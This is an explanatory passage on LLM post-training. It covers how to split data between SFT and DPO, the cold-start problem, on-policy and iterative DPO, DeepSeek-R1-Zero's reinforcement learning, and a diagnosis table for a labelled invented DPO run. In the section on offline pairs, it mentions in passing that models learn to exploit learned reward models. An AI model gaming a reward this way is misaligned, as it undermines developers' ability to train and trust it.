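Example answers cost money, so developers want to know how few a model needs before preference training can work. In experiments on models below 10 billion parameters, using a tenth of the data for SFT was enough to teach an answer format that DPO alone could not. Some recent models skip SFT altogether, but they learn from their own samples and from rewards that a program can check, neither of which a fixed set of preference pairs provides.

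### Dividing a fixed data budget

Raghavendra and colleagues counted each example answer and each preference pair as one training example, then varied how they split a fixed number of examples between SFT and DPO. They tested budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples, with SFT taking 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of the total. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which they trained separately for summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics. They did over 1,000 training runs.

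SFT alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, but larger budgets were better spent on preference data. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, training on 1,250 example answers and 3,750 preference pairs worked about as well as training on 15,000 example answers and 5,000 pairs.

This trend did not hold when the SFT share was zero. DPO alone barely improved the smaller models on any task. With enough preference pairs, larger models got better at summarisation and following instructions, but improved only modestly at mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem.

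In the 10,000-example test on Llama 3.1 8B mentioned earlier, an SFT share of less than 10% improved results on GSM8K by 15–20%. Instruction following improved more gradually. The pattern was similar with KTO in place of DPO, although KTO had worked well without SFT in earlier chat experiments on larger Llama models.

Format explains much of the difference between the tasks. The mathematics data required numbered steps and a final line with only the answer. When the team read 50 test answers from each model, they found that training on 10,000 preference pairs had led the base model to reason in steps but not to follow the exact format. Replacing 1,000 of those pairs with example answers fixed this. Lowering beta improved the mathematics score only slightly.

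The way the team built the mathematics pairs probably made the cold start worse. Both responses in each pair, even for the run "without SFT", came from a Llama 3.1 8B model that had already had SFT on 1,000 mathematics answers. If both responses follow the required format, the format largely cancels out of the DPO loss, and the model mainly learns the difference between a better and a worse solution. The pairs were also close to on-policy for the run with 1,000 SFT examples, but not for the base model, so part of the benefit of a small SFT stage may come from a better match between the model and the pairs.

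Skipping SFT also saves little money at this scale. With GPT-4o as the annotator, an example answer cost $0.0023 and a preference judgement $0.0011, so 1,000 example answers cost about $2.30. Published estimates for human annotators are $0.50 to $1.00 for an answer and $0.67 for a judgement. Training on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics processor that rents for $1.75 an hour, or less than $0.0002 per example. (The paper prints $0.00001, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

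Raghavendra and colleagues also used separate prompts for the two stages, because reusing them had given worse results in early experiments. The common recipe of running SFT on the chosen responses and then DPO on the same pairs reuses every prompt, so a developer with a small budget may get better results by splitting the prompts between the two stages.

### When more SFT makes DPO worse

A model can also have too much SFT. While developing Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with different numbers of SFT and DPO epochs, and one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO worked best. When SFT lasted longer than one epoch, extending DPO made the model worse. The effect was small, since the gain from one epoch of DPO to three was only about a third of a point on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

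After one epoch of DPO, the model ranked all its training pairs correctly. Further DPO still improved its answers if SFT had been short, so perfect accuracy on the training pairs was not a good reason to stop.

Ren and Sutherland found that responses lose probability faster during DPO after a longer SFT stage. This could explain the harm, but Tunstall and colleagues didn't test it. The earlier study of software vulnerabilities showed that the best SFT length also depends on the task. Because the checkpoint that scores best before DPO may not be the best starting point, a developer can save a checkpoint after each SFT epoch, run a short round of DPO from each one, and compare the resulting models.

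### Why sampling from the current model helps

A small SFT stage gives DPO a better starting point, but the DPO loss still can't control responses missing from the data. In the earlier example of displacement, responses outside the pair ended up with 90% of the probability. With fixed preference data, no judge sees those responses. But if the developer samples two new responses from the model, there is an 81% chance that both come from outside the pair, and the bad ones can then become rejected responses in the next round.

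*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* puts this in a formula. Let $P_w$ be how often judges prefer a response to the ones it is paired with, and $P_{w,\theta}$ how often the model's implicit reward predicts they will. For a model with a single parameter, a small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the response's implicit reward by approximately

$$\Delta\hat r_\theta(x,y)\approx 2\eta\,\big(P_w-P_{w,\theta}\big)\,p(x,y)\left(\frac{\partial\hat r_\theta(x,y)}{\partial\theta}\right)^2$$

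where $p(x,y)$ is how often the prompt and response appear in the data. When training starts, the implicit reward predicts 50% for every response. A rambling answer that wins 10% of its comparisons therefore loses probability, but only if it appears in the data. The formula treats each response as independent of the others, so it leaves out the overlapping gradients that cause displacement.

With on-policy data, $p(x,y)$ depends on the model's own probability of writing the response. Training therefore corrects a bad answer more strongly as it becomes more common. But it barely reinforces a good answer that the model almost never writes, and for a base model, that can include nearly all good answers.

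The same paper proves that repeated rounds of on-policy DPO reach the right answer in a simplified model where responses are numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Each round uses the previous policy as its reference. After $t$ rounds, the remaining error is a fraction

$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+2t\sigma_0^2}$$

of the original one, where $\sigma_0^2$ is the variance of the first policy's responses. With beta at 0.1 and a variance of one, less than 5% of the error remains after one round. But the proof assumes that every possible response can appear in the data. A normal distribution guarantees this, whereas a base model may never produce a proper answer in any practical number of samples.

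The gains in the paper's language-model experiment were smaller. The experiment started from an SFT model, Tulu 3 8B, and replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback with the best of the model's own samples, as scored by a reward model. One round of this beat ordinary DPO in 52.7% of comparisons, and two rounds beat it in 58.6%. Because the method improved only the chosen responses, the experiment didn't fully test whether a model benefits from training with its own bad answers as the rejected responses.

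In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested when fresh samples matter most. They trained language models on artificial preferences about response length. When the shortest response was best, good responses were rare under the reference policy, and training on newer samples gave faster and better results. When the best length was the dataset's average of 203 tokens, newer samples made little difference. In the tests where good responses were rare, DPO on fresh samples beat PPO and offline DPO.

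However, drawing the pairs from the model once isn't enough to prevent displacement. In a smaller test, Tajwar and colleagues drew both responses from the reference policy and trained with IPO. The chosen responses became more likely when there were few prompts but less likely when there were many, and the lost probability went to other responses. The loss of refusals described earlier also involved pairs the model had written itself. In both cases, the developers would have needed to draw new samples during training to see which responses had become more likely.

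They also found that off-policy pairs don't always cause displacement. DPO made chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely when it started from an SFT version of Mistral 7B and used UltraFeedback, as in Zephyr's training. On the smaller Pythia-1.4B, with different data, both became less likely. The researchers attribute the difference to Mistral's greater capacity and to UltraFeedback's more distinct responses.

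In practice, preference optimization on a base model is limited by how often the model writes an answer worth choosing. If 2% of its answers are acceptable, 16 samples include at least one acceptable answer for only 28% of prompts, and 64 samples for 73%. If a short SFT stage raises that rate to 50%, two samples are enough for 75% of prompts, which takes much less compute than drawing 64 every time.

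*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training on outside text, which can introduce behavior that a model wouldn't reliably produce, from training on the model's own samples, which corrects what it already does. It classes offline preference training as mostly reshaping existing behavior, even though the text comes from outside the model. This fits the experiments on base models, where DPO was poor at introducing a new format.

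### Skipping SFT when a program can check the answers

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known model to skip SFT successfully. As DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes, the company applied the reinforcement learning method GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. Simple rules then rewarded each answer for a correct result and for putting its reasoning between the required tags. GRPO raises or lowers each answer's probability according to its advantage $A_i$, which it computes from the rewards $r_i$:

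$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If two of 16 answers earn a reward of one and the rest earn zero, their advantages are 2.65 and −0.38, respectively. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the rewards. The format reward helps because it can differ between answers even when none is correct.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built a second model, R1, whose training began with SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The table shows the results after each stage.

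| Training | AIME 2024 | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| R1, after small SFT stage | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, after second SFT stage | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

After the small SFT stage, the model was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions and at chat, but 19 points worse at competition mathematics. Later stages recovered that score, but R1-Zero still beat the final R1 on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, 88.1% to 78.8%.

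R1 also used more SFT than its small first stage suggests. The second SFT stage covered writing and other general tasks as well as reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that this stage started from the base model again, not from the previous checkpoint. For the first stage, people filtered and corrected reasoning from R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without SFT, and included it among the examples.

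DeepSeek argues that human-written answers can limit the model's search for better ways to reason, partly because they often leave out checking and reflection. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) supports this. Reinforcement learning without SFT considerably improved the accuracy of a range of open base models, and starting from ordinary SFT appeared to hold back more advanced reasoning. More SFT is therefore not always better for tasks with checkable answers.

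### Why offline preference pairs are different

R1-Zero's success doesn't show that offline DPO works without SFT, because R1-Zero received feedback on everything it wrote during training. If it rambled to the length limit without giving a result, it couldn't earn the reward for a correct answer. In offline DPO, such an answer has no effect on the loss unless it is in the dataset.

R1-Zero also trained on far more feedback than Zephyr. It trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers, while Zephyr's DPO stage used 64,000 fixed pairs. DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, so the base model was the reference only for the first 400 steps. In the Zephyr run without SFT, the base model remained the reference throughout training.

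Correctness is also easier to check than quality. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because models learn to exploit them during long training. It used them for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage. *DeepSeek-R1* describes scaling up pure reinforcement learning as an open problem for tasks such as writing, where no reliable reward exists. Developers use preference pairs most often for these tasks.

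Iterative DPO falls between the two approaches because it keeps the DPO loss but builds new pairs from the model's own answers in each round. *Dynamic Sampling that Adapts* (2025) applies it to mathematics, starting from base models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In each of eight rounds, the model writes eight answers per question, and the chosen and rejected responses come from these answers. Beta is 0.1 and the learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, the same as in Zephyr, so the main change from offline DPO is the source of the pairs. *Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) lists two more models built with iterative DPO, Qwen2.5-DPO-R1-Zero and Qwen2.5-7B-DPO-VP.

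This works only if the model answers the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Eight attempts will include both right and wrong answers 57% of the time if the model's success rate is 10%, but only 8% of the time if it is 1%. A base model with a lot of mathematical training can therefore supply its own pairs, while a weaker one would produce no pairs for most questions.

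An older experiment suggests that starting without SFT is less stable. *Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024), which is unrelated to the CPO loss described earlier, trained LLaMA2-7B over several rounds on preferences between reasoning steps that the model generated itself. Without SFT, performance rose by 4% after two rounds but declined with further training, whereas with SFT first it levelled off. The experiment used one small model and one question-answering test, so it is weak evidence about current models.

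*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calls a form of iterative DPO with 8 or 16 samples per prompt the "current industry standard for iterative alignment". But its experiments start from instruction-tuned models, so the label doesn't mean the industry has stopped using SFT.

### What recent pipelines keep

Developers have mostly shortened SFT or changed its purpose. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it described a light SFT stage, then online reinforcement learning, then a light DPO stage. Meta had found that too much SFT or DPO could restrict what the model explored during reinforcement learning, so it removed more than half of its SFT data as too easy. The model still started with SFT but learned more through reinforcement learning.

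In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) still trained both of their main models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. They report that the model that reasons before it answers improved at each stage. They say DPO extended its reasoning beyond what SFT could achieve and prepared it for reinforcement learning. For the model that answers directly, they adjusted response lengths in the preference data to encourage short answers. The versions without SFT, mentioned earlier, are for research on how a base model's training data affect reinforcement learning.

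*WildTrace* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, used a similar sequence for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, with two epochs of SFT and one of DPO. The learning rate was 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for DPO, so the DPO stage still made much smaller corrections. Beta was 5, which would be extremely high for a loss that sums over tokens. If the loss averaged over tokens instead, a beta of 5 would be equivalent to 0.025 in a summed loss for two responses of 200 tokens each.

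Smaller open models from 2026, such as CantoneseLLM v2 and Manacá-1B-Instruct-2, have also kept SFT. *EngGPT2* follows SFT with preference training for its Italian and English model, then merges the SFT and preference-trained versions to combine their strengths.

Skipping SFT saves too little computing time to be worthwhile. All of EngGPT2's post-training, including SFT and preference training, used about 4,000 of roughly 250,000 processor hours, or 1.6%. At the developers' estimate of €2 an hour, post-training cost about €8,000 of a total of roughly €500,000. A team that wants to save on SFT has more to gain by using fewer and better examples.

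### Base models that have already seen instructions

Some of the work of SFT now happens before a model is called a base model. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and reasoning traces in OLMo 3's midtraining to prepare the model for later stages. This midtraining used 100 billion tokens and came between ordinary pretraining and training on long documents. EngGPT2's midtraining also included specialized reasoning data.

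Instruction data can also enter pretraining by accident. DeepSeek collected only web pages and e-books for DeepSeek-V3-Base, but found that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of worked reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* credits this exposure with enabling the base model to produce plausible solutions, which reinforcement learning could then select. So although R1-Zero skipped the SFT stage, its base model had already seen text much like SFT data.

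The OLMo 3 base model that Karouzos and colleagues made safer with DPO alone had already been trained on instruction data during midtraining, while Mistral 7B and the Pythia models may have been trained on much less of it. A newer base model could therefore need less SFT than the 2023 and 2024 experiments suggest, although a few instructions in midtraining don't guarantee that it can use a particular chat template.

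Ettinger and colleagues point out that most research on reinforcement learning from base models uses models with undisclosed training data. If those data include the test questions, even random rewards can seem to improve the model. Developers can test the model directly instead of relying on the label "base". They can put a few hundred prompts into the intended chat template and count how many answers address the prompt and end properly.

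### Diagnosing one run

The same counts help explain a failed DPO run. Average length alone can make repetition look like mild wordiness. In the mathematics experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues, answers after DPO without SFT averaged 568 characters, against 457 in the training data. In a sample answer about the price of a pair of boots, the model wrote the line "The total cost of the boots and the two pairs of heels" five times, each time with the same wrong sum. With 1,000 SFT examples before DPO, answers averaged 446 characters, and the model solved the problem correctly.

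The following run is invented, but its numbers follow patterns from the experiments. A developer applies DPO to a base model, with a beta of 0.1 and the base model as the reference. At each checkpoint, the developer measures log probabilities on held-out preference pairs and samples answers of up to 1,024 tokens to 200 new prompts.

| Measure | Before DPO | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
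| Log probability, chosen | −240 | −232 | −262 |
| Log probability, rejected | −210 | −212 | −282 |
| Margin | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Answers that stop before the limit | 35% | 45% | 30% |
| Average tokens, answers that stop | 150 | 170 | 190 |
| Average tokens, all answers | 718 | 640 | 774 |
| Answers with a sentence repeated three times | 30% | 22% | 50% |

Only 35% of answers in the first column stop, because the base model hasn't learned where an answer ends. This is the main problem, and neither displacement nor length bias can be causing it, since DPO hasn't started yet.

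At 200 steps, DPO is working as intended. The chosen response has gained 8 in log probability and the rejected one has lost 2, for a margin of 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. In a chosen response of 200 tokens, a gain of 8 makes each token only about 4% more likely on average, which is far too little to teach a new format. More answers stop than before, but chance could explain much of the improvement. With 200 prompts, each percentage is uncertain by about plus or minus seven points.

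By 1,000 steps, the chosen response is less likely than it was before training. The margin looks excellent only because the probability of the rejected response has fallen further. Repetition has also more than doubled since step 200, so the lost probability is probably going to worse answers. More training won't help much, because the weight on a typical pair is now below 0.01.

The average length of all answers mostly reflects the low stop rate. Answers that do stop have grown by only 40 tokens, so a length penalty would address that minor growth without fixing the stop rate.

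The developer should therefore go back to the base model and run one epoch of SFT on about 1,000 good answers, including the end token in the loss. If nearly all of the SFT model's answers then stop, it can be both the starting point and the reference for a new DPO run on the same preference pairs. If many still run on, the developer should check the chat template and the end token before trying DPO again.

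The second run may still go wrong, but missing SFT would then be a less likely cause. These are the main patterns to look for:

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Few answers stop, even before DPO | Missing or faulty SFT | SFT with the end token in the loss |
| Chosen responses become less likely, but new answers are good | Benign displacement | No change to the loss; keep sampling |
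| Chosen responses become less likely, and new answers get worse | Harmful displacement, often from similar pairs | An earlier checkpoint, more distinct pairs or a supervised term |
| Answers stop but grow much longer | Length bias in the pairs or the loss | Pairs of similar length, or a length penalty |
| Repetition is rare after SFT but rises during DPO | Possible squeezing, or formatting tokens in the loss | Shorter training, fresh samples from the model, or loops as rejected responses |
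| The margin is above 3, but answers hardly change | The policy is still too close to the reference | A lower beta, or SFT on answers like the chosen ones |

Several of these can happen at once, so the developer should change one thing at a time and sample answers to the same prompts after each change. For example, if lowering beta improves the answers but fewer of them stop, the next step is to restore the old beta and try more SFT.
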